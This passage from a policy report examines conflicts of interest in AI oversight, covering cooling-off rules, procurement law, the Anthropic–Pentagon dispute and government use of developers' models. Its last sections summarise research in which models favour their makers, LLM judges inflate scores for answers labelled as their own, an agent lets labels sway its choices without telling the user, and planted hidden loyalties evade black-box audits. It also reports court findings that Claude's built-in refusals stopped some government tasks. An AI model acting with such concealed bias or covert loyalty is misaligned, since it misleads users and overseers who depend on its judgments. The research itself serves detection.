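Recent presidents have added an ethics pledge for their appointees. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office to inspectors general (2026), Trump's first-term pledge required lobbyists entering government to stay out of issues on which they had lobbied in the previous two years, and Biden's barred them from joining agencies they had lobbied in that time. The pledges also restricted lobbying after an appointee left. Trump's restriction was set to last five years, but he released his appointees from it at the end of his first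 term. He has issued no pledge in his second term, so appointees who leave now are bound only by the statute and any promises they made individually.

### British rules after the advisory committee

Until October 2025, former British ministers and the most senior civil servants had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before they took an outside job. The committee could recommend a delay or conditions, usually including a ban on lobbying the government for two years after leaving office. It couldn't block a job or punish anyone who ignored its advice.

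The government then abolished the committee. The Prime Minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over cases involving ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those involving the most senior officials. The government also said that ministers who seriously broke the rules would have to repay their severance pay. For a cabinet minister this is about £17,000, which is too little to deter someone an AI company wants to hire for a senior job.

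Neither body normally deals with the people who test models. A civil servant below the top grades applies to her own department for permission, if she needs it at all. For a tester at AISI, that is the department responsible for the institute. Her managers know better than an outside commission which developers' secrets she has seen, but they may also want to stay on good terms with the developer that is hiring her.

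### Whether cooling-off rules work

In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used the pay threshold for the American one-year restrictions to measure how much officials care about their future jobs. If officials want to avoid the restrictions, many should earn just less than the threshold. In pay records from 2004 to 2021, the researchers found clusters of salaries just below the threshold at 33 agencies, including several financial regulators. They estimate that 49% of staff at those agencies responded to the threshold and gave up about $6,400 in pay to stay under it.

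The SEC provided a useful test because its staff were exempt from the restrictions until 2013. The cluster appeared there only from 2014. SEC lawyers who earned more than the threshold, and so now had fewer outside job options, also began to bring more enforcement actions. This is good evidence that a cooling-off rule can change what officials do while they are still in office. It also fits the idea that leniency mostly affects which cases the SEC brings, since deHaan and colleagues had studied how hard its lawyers pressed cases after filing them.

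Kalmenovitz and colleagues then used a model to estimate what other policies would do.

| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in the supply of people willing to work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the one-year restrictions | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Extend them to two years | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Double the chance of catching and reprimanding a lenient official | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

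The last row comes from *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), the researchers' own summary of their work. In the model, a longer ban has little effect, partly because more officials would keep their pay under the threshold. Better detection has a much larger effect, but it also makes government work less attractive to people who planned to use it as a route to industry.

These figures are rough. Six months earlier, Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) reported from a previous draft that doubling the restrictions would reduce leniency by 2%, four times the later estimate. That draft also found clusters of pay at only 13 agencies. Both drafts found that a longer ban would have a small effect, and that is probably the safest conclusion.

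Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, compared electricity prices between 1960 and 1996 in American states that had and hadn't restricted the jobs officials could take after leaving office. State commissioners set these prices, and a lenient commissioner would let them rise. In the first four years after a state passed a law, industrial customers paid 5% to 9% less than Law and Long's model would otherwise predict. They found no significant effect after that, and none for households or shops at any point.

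Even temporarily, the laws may have reduced prices by only a few per cent. In the five years before they passed, industrial prices in those states were already about 3% to 4% lower on the same measure, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. Law and Long suggest the effect didn't last because rising costs eventually forced prices up, or because electricity companies found other ways to influence commissioners.

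The laws may also have made it harder to keep good people. Commissioners served under seven years on average, but those who couldn't later work on their old cases served about three years less than others. They were also about 40 percentage points less likely to move to a private job. Both findings come from a sample of only 97 people. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise. The laws didn't necessarily cause this difference, because states with weaker commissions might have been more likely to pass them.

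For an AI overseer, the cost could be much higher than these averages. Suppose a tester earns $180,000 in government and could earn $600,000 at a developer. A ban on working for any developer for a year after she leaves would cost her $420,000 if she earned $180,000 elsewhere in the meantime. If she spent three years in government, that would come to $140,000 a year, so the agency would have to pay her nearly twice as much to make up for it. A one-year ban on contacting her old agency would cost her almost nothing if the developer wanted her for research.

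A contact ban is therefore worth having, especially for an agency's leaders, whose calls former subordinates may find hard to refuse. A long ban on working for developers is harder to justify for testers. A less burdensome rule would require a tester to report any serious conversation with a developer about a job within a few days, and would take her off tests of that company and its rivals from then on. If she does leave for a developer, another team could repeat some of the work she did on its models in her last year. She would know in advance that this might happen, and the repeated work would raise the chance of detecting favoritism without delaying her next job.

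### Counting the officials who have left

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists over 100 former senior Biden administration staff who have gone to work in the AI industry. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, last updated the list on 10 August 2026. It searched for former officials at AI companies and on their boards, judged seniority from job titles and responsibilities, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

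Their broad definition of the AI industry includes developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but also chip makers, defence firms, start-ups, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms that prominently back AI start-ups. A former official who helps a venture capital fund choose medical start-ups could count as much as one who lobbies for OpenAI.

A total of 100 people would equal less than 3% of the about 4,000 posts a president fills with political appointees, and the list isn't limited to appointees. The true number is probably higher, though, because the researchers could include only people they found. Nobody has published a similar count for banks or drug companies that would show whether AI companies hire unusually many former officials.

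Most of Biden's appointees had to find new jobs in January 2025, whether or not they had planned to join an AI company. The Revolving Door Project accepts that the Trump administration may have pushed out some career officials too, but argues that they could have found work outside AI. Writing for the group in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) calls the revolving door "another tool in the AI industry's toolbox" for getting weak rules and lucrative contracts. The count shows that AI companies want people who know how government works and who may return to power under another Democratic president, but it doesn't record what those people decided in office, so it can't show that any of them did the companies a favour while there.

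Some moves are closer to oversight. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In Britain, Rishi Sunak, whose government created the UK AI Safety Institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, 15 months after he stopped being Prime Minister. He took the roles on condition that he not lobby the government until two years after he left office. In December 2025, George Osborne, who was chancellor until 2016, agreed to join OpenAI to lead its work with governments. Matt Clifford moved to Anthropic in 2026.

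The concern about Osborne is his contacts in government. He had been out of office for nine years, so no ordinary cooling-off period would have affected him, and he is very unlikely to have made policy in the hope of a job at a company that was only months old when he left the Treasury. Sunak and Kelly had both dealt with AI developers shortly before they left their posts, so it is reasonable to ask whether the prospect of such jobs affected their decisions. No public evidence suggests that it did, and both had helped to set up government testing of the companies' models.

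A more useful count would cover everyone who left an AI overseer, including those who didn't join a developer. It would record when each person first discussed the new job, which companies' models they had worked on in the previous two years, and whether the new job involved contact with government. An overseer already holds most of this information and could publish it each year without names. If half of a team's testers left for developers, and most of those who left had tested their new employer's models in their last six months at the agency, the agency would know which results to check first.

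## Buying AI from a company the government also oversees

Disclosure, recusal and job bans all deal with what an individual official might gain. A purchase can create a conflict even when no official gains anything, because the agency itself comes to depend on the company.

Suppose a department gives 10,000 staff an AI assistant, and they come to rely on it for letters, case files and computer code. A testing team in the same department then finds that outsiders can trick the model into leaking documents. If the team reports the flaw as serious, the department may have to switch off the assistant and explain why it bought it in the first place. Its managers would much rather hear that the flaw is minor. The Commerce Department could face this problem because it houses CAISI and can also buy AI for its own staff.

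The supplier may also help write the standard for judging its product. An agency has to describe the model it wants before buying one, and the people best able to do that often work for AI developers. The chemical-risk questions that Scale AI wrote with CAISI raise a similar concern, because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Nobody has shown that the questions favour Meta. Agencies could check by comparing how Meta's models score on Scale's questions and on similar questions from a source with no ties to a developer.

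### Three kinds of conflict in procurement law

Under American procurement rules, a firm can have a conflict of interest even if none of its employees does. An organizational conflict of interest exists when a contractor's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage over competitors. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* lists three types, which developed through legal decisions.

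| Type | What can go wrong | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Biased ground rules | A company helps write the requirements for a purchase and steers them towards its own product | A developer advises an agency on what "safe enough" should mean, then bids with a model that already has the features it recommended |
| Unequal access to information | A company learns something confidential under one contract that helps it win another | A developer runs the assistant that purchasing staff use, and its employees can read rivals' prices in the staff's drafts |
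| Impaired objectivity | A company has to judge something in which it has a stake | An agency pays a developer to test several models for dangerous abilities, and one of the models is the developer's own |

These rules cover companies that hold or seek government contracts. They may not apply when a developer lends a model under a voluntary testing agreement, or when a company writes a benchmark as an unpaid partner. They also don't address an agency's dependence on its supplier, so they would not help the testing team that found the leak.

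The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchases. Under the FAR, contracting officers have long had to look for these conflicts early and deal with significant ones before awarding a contract. In January 2025, following an order from Congress, the government proposed stronger rules (Federal Register, 2025). The proposal would have moved the rules from Part 9, on contractors' qualifications, to Part 3, on improper business practices, and defined the three types of conflict. According to Policy Risk's *Government Finally Notices Contractors Might Have Conflicts of Interest*, bidders would also have had to disclose relevant relationships and explain how they would handle any conflict, and winners would have had to report new ones.

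The Trump administration then began rewriting the whole FAR. According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), this is the most comprehensive rewrite in over 40 years and aims to replace detailed rules with principles. Agencies already apply the new text through "class deviations", which let them depart from the official regulation until the government finishes changing it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, has used its version of Part 9 since 3 November 2025.

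The new Part 3 leaves out the 2025 proposal, although the council that writes the FAR has promised to issue a policy on these conflicts later. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) covers four formal proposals from June 2026, which would change Part 3 but not Part 9. An official buying AI should therefore check her agency's version of Part 9. She should also write a duty to disclose conflicts into the contract, because the proposed general duty hasn't taken effect.

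### McKinsey and Darleen Druyun

The consulting firm McKinsey advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) while it also advised makers of opioid painkillers, whose products the FDA regulates. *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), a House Oversight Committee staff report, found that the agency had awarded McKinsey more than $140 million in contracts since 2008. At least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers on related subjects, in some cases at the same time. One of the opioid makers, Purdue Pharma, made OxyContin and paid McKinsey about $93 million between 2004 and 2019.

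McKinsey said that its FDA work concerned the agency's operations, not particular drugs. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the way an agency organises its safety work affects every company it regulates. In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle federal investigations of its work for Purdue. The settlement also covered an allegation that it had failed to tell the FDA about its conflict of interest. It is unclear whether McKinsey's consultants changed any FDA decision on opioids.

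Darleen Druyun's case was corruption by an individual. In 2002, as a senior Air Force procurement official, she discussed a job with Boeing while negotiating a deal worth about $20 billion to lease 100 tanker aircraft from the company. Boeing hired her at $250,000 a year. She later admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to Boeing. She also admitted favouring the company in earlier decisions, including a $4 billion contract to modernise C-130 transport planes and a $412 million payment for work on the C-17. Boeing had given jobs to her daughter and her daughter's future husband at her request.

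A judge sentenced Druyun to nine months in prison in 2004, and Congress stopped the lease. Boeing paid $615 million in a 2006 settlement that also covered its misuse of a competitor's documents. Druyun's annual salary was about one eighty-thousandth of the value of the tanker deal, which shows how little a company may need to spend to influence a large purchase.

A prosecutor could charge Druyun because she had negotiated for a job while working on the company's contract. McKinsey's conflict could have existed even if every consultant had behaved well, and the FDA could have found it only by asking what else the firm was doing. An AI overseer that hires a consultancy or a testing company should therefore ask for a list of the firm's AI clients as well as its employees' shareholdings.

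### Almost free licences and the Pentagon's contracts

In August and September 2025, the GSA announced very cheap AI licences for federal agencies under a programme called OneGov. The developers offered them at these prices:

| Developer | Price | Original term |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Until August 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | One year from August 2025 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Through 2026 |
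| xAI | $0.42 per agency | 18 months from September 2025, so until March 2027 |

On those terms, only xAI's offer lasts into 2027, and agencies that rely on the others will have to renegotiate or switch products. The offers benefited the government by letting staff try the products before their agencies committed much money. It also helped that several developers took part, so no single company got all the new users. But each agency may settle on one product, and a developer that charges $1 presumably expects to make money later.

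The Pentagon signed larger agreements in mid-2025 with the same four developers, each worth up to $200 million, though the companies may receive much less. Even the full amount is small for companies of this size. Anthropic raised $30 billion in early 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, and $200 million is less than 1% of that. A military contract also gives a developer users, security clearances and a reputation for reliability, which may be worth more than the payments.

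Many people in the military now use these models through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Hickok (2026) reports in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that more than 3 million people have access to it. Nextgov/FCW reported almost 1.7 million users in July 2026. The higher figure probably includes people who have access but have not used the platform.

### What it costs to leave after a $1 licence

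Suppose the department with 10,000 users paid $1 for its first year. The developer now wants $30 per user per month, and a rival offers an equally good product for $20. The department has also built 50 tools that work only with the first developer's model. It has to choose a supplier for the next two years.

| Cost over two years | Stay at $30 | Move to the rival at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | $7.2 million | $4.8 million |
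| Two hours of retraining per user, at $60 an hour | None | $1.2 million |
| Rebuilding 50 tools, at $50,000 each | None | $2.5 million |
| New security review | None | $0.3 million |
| Total | $7.2 million | $8.8 million |

The department saves $1.6 million by staying, although the rival charges a third less. The first developer could raise its price to almost $37 before moving became cheaper, which is 83% more than the rival charges. (These figures are only illustrative.)

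The same costs affect oversight. If the testing team finds a flaw serious enough to make the department drop the model, acting on the report will cost the department $1.6 million, besides the disruption. If the department had instead built its tools to work with any supplier's model, so that adapting them cost $10,000 each, moving would cost $6.8 million in total and the department would save $400,000 by leaving. Its managers would then have much less reason to resent the finding.

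An agency that can switch AI vendors cheaply is therefore better protected against conflicts of interest, and it also saves money. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to avoid depending on one AI vendor, for instance by making sure they could move their data. An agency can best do this before it signs the $1 licence, while developers are still competing for its business.

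An agency may also need a long time to stop using a company's products. When the Pentagon decided to drop Anthropic in March 2026, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products "as soon as practical" and gave them up to 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That would be a long time to keep using a model with a dangerous flaw.

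### Vendors that assess themselves

An agency that depends on a supplier needs good independent evidence of how well the product works. OMB's rules for buying language models don't guarantee it. In December 2025, OMB required these models to be truthful and politically neutral (memo M-26-04), but it let vendors supply most of the evidence. Vendors summarize how they trained the model, what risks they identified and how it scored on standard tests. Hickok points out that OMB didn't set a minimum level of detail, and that the AI industry often writes the tests.

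OMB also told agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most large developers already had contracts by then, so the new requirements may not apply to them until renewal. Vendors must provide a way for users to report bad answers, but Hickok notes that these complaints usually go to the vendor, not the government. A developer could therefore know that its product was failing in several agencies while each agency thought it had an isolated problem.

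Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has long campaigned for independent evaluation, so the criticism isn't neutral, but it is fair. The government has said that its shared AI platform for civilian agencies, USAi, has no guardrails beyond the ones the developers provide. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". Hickok and other critics had complained about xAI's Grok, but by March 2026 the administration had expanded its use instead of imposing any penalty. (Bias in a purchased model raises problems of its own when an overseer uses that model in its work.)

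Practical reasons support OMB's approach. A small agency can't test a frontier model thoroughly, and hundreds of agencies repeating the same tests would waste the time of scarce experts. But one public body could test each model and share the results with every buyer. OMB's April 2025 memo on buying AI already requires independent evaluation, and the December memo is meant to complement it. An agency could reasonably still ask for an independent evaluation when it buys a language model.

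### When the buyer punishes the supplier

A government that buys from a company can also put pressure on it. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said the Pentagon would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors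 could not do business with the company, even outside their defence work.

In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This was the first time the government had applied the label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

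Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government's only written justification for its three measures was a four-page memo, which came after two of them. Lin also found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, so the company couldn't enforce its two restrictions by technical means. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but not to impose such broad penalties, and she permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*).

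On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other statute by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. The judges noted that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The parties had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in a current overseas operation.

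The judges disagreed partly about what counts as a supply chain risk. The majority thought a company's conduct could make it one, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate, deceptive sabotage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority's reading lets the government treat ordinary licence terms as a security threat. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, which would benefit from a narrower reading. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) makes the best argument for the Pentagon, that an army can't safely rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses.

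The two courts' findings about Claude are easier to reconcile than their legal conclusions. A developer can train a model to refuse some tasks and still be unable to change it after delivery. Lin noted that one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon had a legitimate interest in knowing how the next version would behave, but it could have protected itself by testing that version or buying from another company.

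For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court hadn't decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

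The dispute matters for oversight because the same government also tests Anthropic's models. A tester may find it easier to report a serious flaw in a product her government has just banned than to report that the product is safe. She may also hesitate to criticise a supplier the government has just chosen, such as OpenAI, which made its own Pentagon deal hours after the government punished Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Developers have seen that they can lose customers throughout the defence industry over a public disagreement about safety, so they may become less willing to tell the government when a model isn't reliable enough for a task.

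### Technology officials at Homeland Security

The people who choose technology for an agency can also have conflicts of interest. *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump's DHS* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes several cases at the Department of Homeland Security. In September 2025 the department awarded a subsidiary of CACI International a five-year, $983 million contract to provide computer support to its chief information officer's organisation, choosing it from 30 competitors. Less than two months later Chris Granger, the deputy chief information officer, left to join CACI.

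The Procurement Integrity Act bars officials who took part in awarding a contract of more than $10 million from accepting pay from the winning company for a year. CACI said that Granger had no role in the award, that it reviewed his ethics restrictions before making him an offer, and that he works in a different part of the company. Jerry McGinn, a procurement expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the chief information officer and the deputy would probably take part in a decision on a contract for their whole office. McGinn was describing normal practice and had no evidence about this award.

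Wilkinson also examines Dave Larrimore, who spent nearly four years in senior technology posts at the department, including chief AI officer. In that time Amivero, a technology services company, won many more contracts from the department, and Larrimore later made a move similar to Granger's. The ethics experts and lawyers Wilkinson consulted didn't call these moves illegal, and everyone involved denies wrongdoing. Growth in a company's contracts is weak evidence of favouritism unless someone knows which contracts the official influenced and how the competing bids compared.

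CACI and Amivero don't build frontier models, but the same rules apply to officials who buy from companies that do. The $10 million threshold works poorly for AI. An official who arranges a $1 licence for a whole department could apparently join the developer the next day without breaking the pay ban, even if the deal led to millions of dollars in later sales. An agency could close this gap by basing its own threshold on the number of users or the expected cost after the introductory price ends.

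### Avoid, neutralise, mitigate or waive

Contracting officers can respond to an organizational conflict in four ways, and they should normally consider them in this order.

An agency can **avoid** the conflict by keeping the conflicted company out of the work. It can bar a developer that helps write the requirements from bidding, and bar a company that sells to developers from judging their models. The FDA could have avoided McKinsey's conflict fairly easily, because many other consultancies could have done the work. An agency can also avoid depending on one AI supplier by using two. In the earlier example, giving 500 of the 10,000 staff the rival's product at $20 a month would cost $120,000 a year, and some staff would already know how to use it if the department had to switch.

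An agency can neutralise a conflict of interest by keeping the company involved but removing its advantage or its control over the result. If a developer has seen confidential information about a purchase, the agency can give every bidder the same information, unless that information contains a rival's secrets. If the agency needs developers' advice on a standard, it can consult several of them, publish a draft and have its own staff write the final version. Developers might still agree on a standard that is easy for all of them to meet, so people from outside the industry should also comment.

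An agency can **mitigate** a conflict by reducing the risk and accepting that some will remain. An information barrier inside a company can keep the staff who run a government system away from the staff who prepare its bids, but it does little for impaired objectivity. Even behind a perfect barrier, testers assessing their own company's model know who employs them, and the whole company profits if the model passes. The Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about federal contracts, has generally taken the same view of barriers in such cases. When objectivity is at risk, a different firm should do that part of the work.

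An agency can **waive** the conflict by accepting it in writing. The long-standing FAR text allows a senior official to do this if applying the rule would not be in the government's interest. A waiver can be reasonable in an emergency, for example if only one developer can help investigate an attack on its own model. The agency should publish its reasons, set an end date and have someone else check the most important result.

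The main objection to avoidance is that there are few suppliers. Suppose six developers can meet an agency's needs and one helped write the requirements. Excluding it leaves five, which is enough for competition. But if the work requires a clearance that only two developers have, excluding one leaves the other with no competition on price. The agency would then do better to rewrite the requirements with independent help and let both bid. The FAR has long made a similar allowance for companies that develop a new system and then want to produce it, because the government often picks them for being ahead of other companies.

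The objection is much weaker when the agency is hiring someone to judge a model. A tester doesn't need to sell frontier models, so the agency can also turn to universities, nonprofit groups and other governments' testers. Some of these will have worked for developers or received money from them, and the best may be busy. The agency may have to pay more or wait longer for an independent test. It can still ask the developer's engineers technical questions without letting them decide whether the model passes.

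## Using a developer's model to oversee developers

An agency can exclude a company with a conflict of interest from its testing contracts and still use that company's model to summarise the test results. Officials increasingly rely on commercial models to read evidence, draft rules and grade answers. The few companies that make the best models are also the ones that AI overseers test and regulate.

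A model owns no shares and has no prospect of a future job, so most safeguards designed for officials don't fit it. But its developer controlled its training, and thousands of officials may use the same model. A slight bias could push many decisions in the same direction without making any single decision look odd.

### Where governments already use these models

In December 2025 the US Transportation Department showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. Staff told ProPublica that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later said that it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule from Gemini, and that "we want good enough". A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

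Aviation rules have little to do with Google's business. But the department also regulates the safety of self-driving cars, and Google's parent company owns Waymo, which runs robotaxis. If the department used Gemini to draft a rule on robotaxis, that would create a conflict of interest.

In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant for staff ranging from scientific reviewers to investigators. The consulting firm Deloitte built it on Anthropic's Claude. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, the FDA began moving Elsa to Gemini. *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026) warned drug companies that this was a bigger change than it sounded, because Deloitte had tuned Elsa's document search and prompts to Claude. If reviewers used both versions on one application, the official record could contain inconsistent analyses.

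The FDA issues guidance on AI to drug companies, as Law360 notes, but its drug reviews aren't AI oversight. According to Hogan Lovells, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett suggested that future AI systems might go through a safety evaluation before release "like an FDA drug". If the evaluators used an assistant like Elsa, one developer's model would help judge its competitors' models.

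The clearest use in AI oversight itself is in Britain. Anthropic reports that AISI made Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic's fellowship programme, a major part of its tests for whether models tend to sabotage research. In Petri, an "auditor" model simulates situations for the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. AISI has used its sabotage tests on several of Anthropic's own models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

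Petri saves AISI work, and outsiders can check its open code for flaws. But a developer that designs a test can influence what counts as misbehaviour, and the conflict would be greater if one Claude model judged another. IT Brief UK reported that Anthropic has since handed Petri to another organisation, Meridian Labs. This reduces Anthropic's control over the tool, but whoever runs a test still has to choose which model acts as the judge.

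Nobody has shown that a developer's model changed an official decision in its maker's favour. The evidence of bias comes from experiments, which have studied favouritism towards the maker acquired in training, models' preference for their own answers when grading, and loyalties deliberately hidden in them.

### Favour for the model's maker

A model can learn to favour its developer without anyone intending it. For example, the developer might train it on documents in which employees describe the company warmly.

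In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts. Other models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourably it treated the company. Finke and Casper adjusted for how damaging each story was and how lenient each model was with all companies, so their estimates measure only the extra leniency that models showed their own developer. An estimate of 1 would mean total favouritism.

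| Company | Estimated favouritism | Rough equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.6 points |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.3 points |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.2 points |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.1 points |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | No significant effect |
| Meta | −0.003 | No significant effect |
| Google | −0.011 | No significant effect |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for Google is mildly reassuring about the Transportation Department and the FDA, which both use Gemini, but a model that discusses news stories fairly may not handle a regulator's files as fairly.

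At all four companies whose models showed a significant effect, the newest model showed the least favouritism. Developers may be reducing the problem, or newer models may behave better because they detect tests more often. Two Claude models mentioned the possibility of being tested in at least 23 answers.

The experiment doesn't show whether any company intended the bias. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should be cautious about actions that could harm the company's reputation, but should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. Finke and Casper also raise the possibility that a model could come to protect its maker's reputation as a goal of its own, without instruction.

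A model that summarises evidence can also favour its maker through what it includes. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts in which a user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one, changing only the names of the two employers. One well-known paper argues that workers can make a dull job more meaningful, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. An official who read one of these answers would see a reasonable list of real research and could not know what the other version contained.

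Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, while the other models almost never did. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their maker in this test, and Google's were slightly biased against Google. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Claude because the researchers developed most of their tests on it. They describe its bias towards Anthropic as small.

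The two studies have different findings about OpenAI, probably because they used different tasks. An agency therefore can't rely on a general ranking of suppliers and should test a model on the kind of work it will do.

### Models that grade answers

Testing teams often have too many answers to read, so they use a model to grade them. The model may be too generous if it grades its own answers or those of a related model. This bias is hard to measure because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a model that scores its own answers highly may simply have written good ones.

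Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Each of ten models made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The models wrote no text, so a judge couldn't recognise its own style. The same ten models then scored every selection out of 7 without knowing which model had made it.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also gave Kimi's selections high scores. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The remaining preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

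The researchers then told each judge that a selection was either "your own" or "from another language model". Judges scored selections labelled as their own about 0.4 points higher, whether or not the label was true.

Blind grading may work less well for ordinary writing, which has a style that a judge can favour. *Play Favorites* (2025) used a method designed to separate bias from quality, and found that some models favoured their own answers and those of models from the same family. Other models marked their own answers down. In *UDA* (2025), the bias ranged from −38% to +90% across judges on one set of questions. Buying a more capable model may not reduce the bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared 20 models and found that the more capable ones often weren't less biased. Having the judge score several aspects of an answer separately reduced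 the bias by 31.5% on average.

An AI agent can favour answers labelled as coming from its own developer's models, even when nobody points out the labels. Betley and colleagues asked AI agents to pick the best of four answers to each question in a spreadsheet. One model had written all the answers, but the spreadsheet attributed them at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. An unbiased agent would have picked each label 25% of the time. On a set of maths problems, Anthropic's agent picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on maths. Neither agent told the user that the labels had affected its choices.

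Asking the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

General requests for neutrality did even less in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025). In one task, GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-based chatbot at 4.77 and a Gemini-based one at 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12. Across several tasks of this kind, the models' answers favoured the product or person linked to their supposed identity 65.6% of the time. Asking them to be "neutral and unbiased" reduced that to 64.9%. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to remove names from files instead of asking a model to ignore them.

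### Hidden loyalties and who should look for them

A developer, or someone who has gained access to its systems, could secretly train a model to serve a particular person or organisation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish three levels of this. A model might have a broad political slant, which ordinary tests can usually detect. It might misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger. Or it might look for chances to help that person or organisation in many situations, which they thought current models couldn't yet do well.

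There is no public evidence that anyone has put a hidden loyalty into a model that a government uses, but experiments suggest that one would be hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted one in small open models and found that auditors who could only question the models usually missed it.

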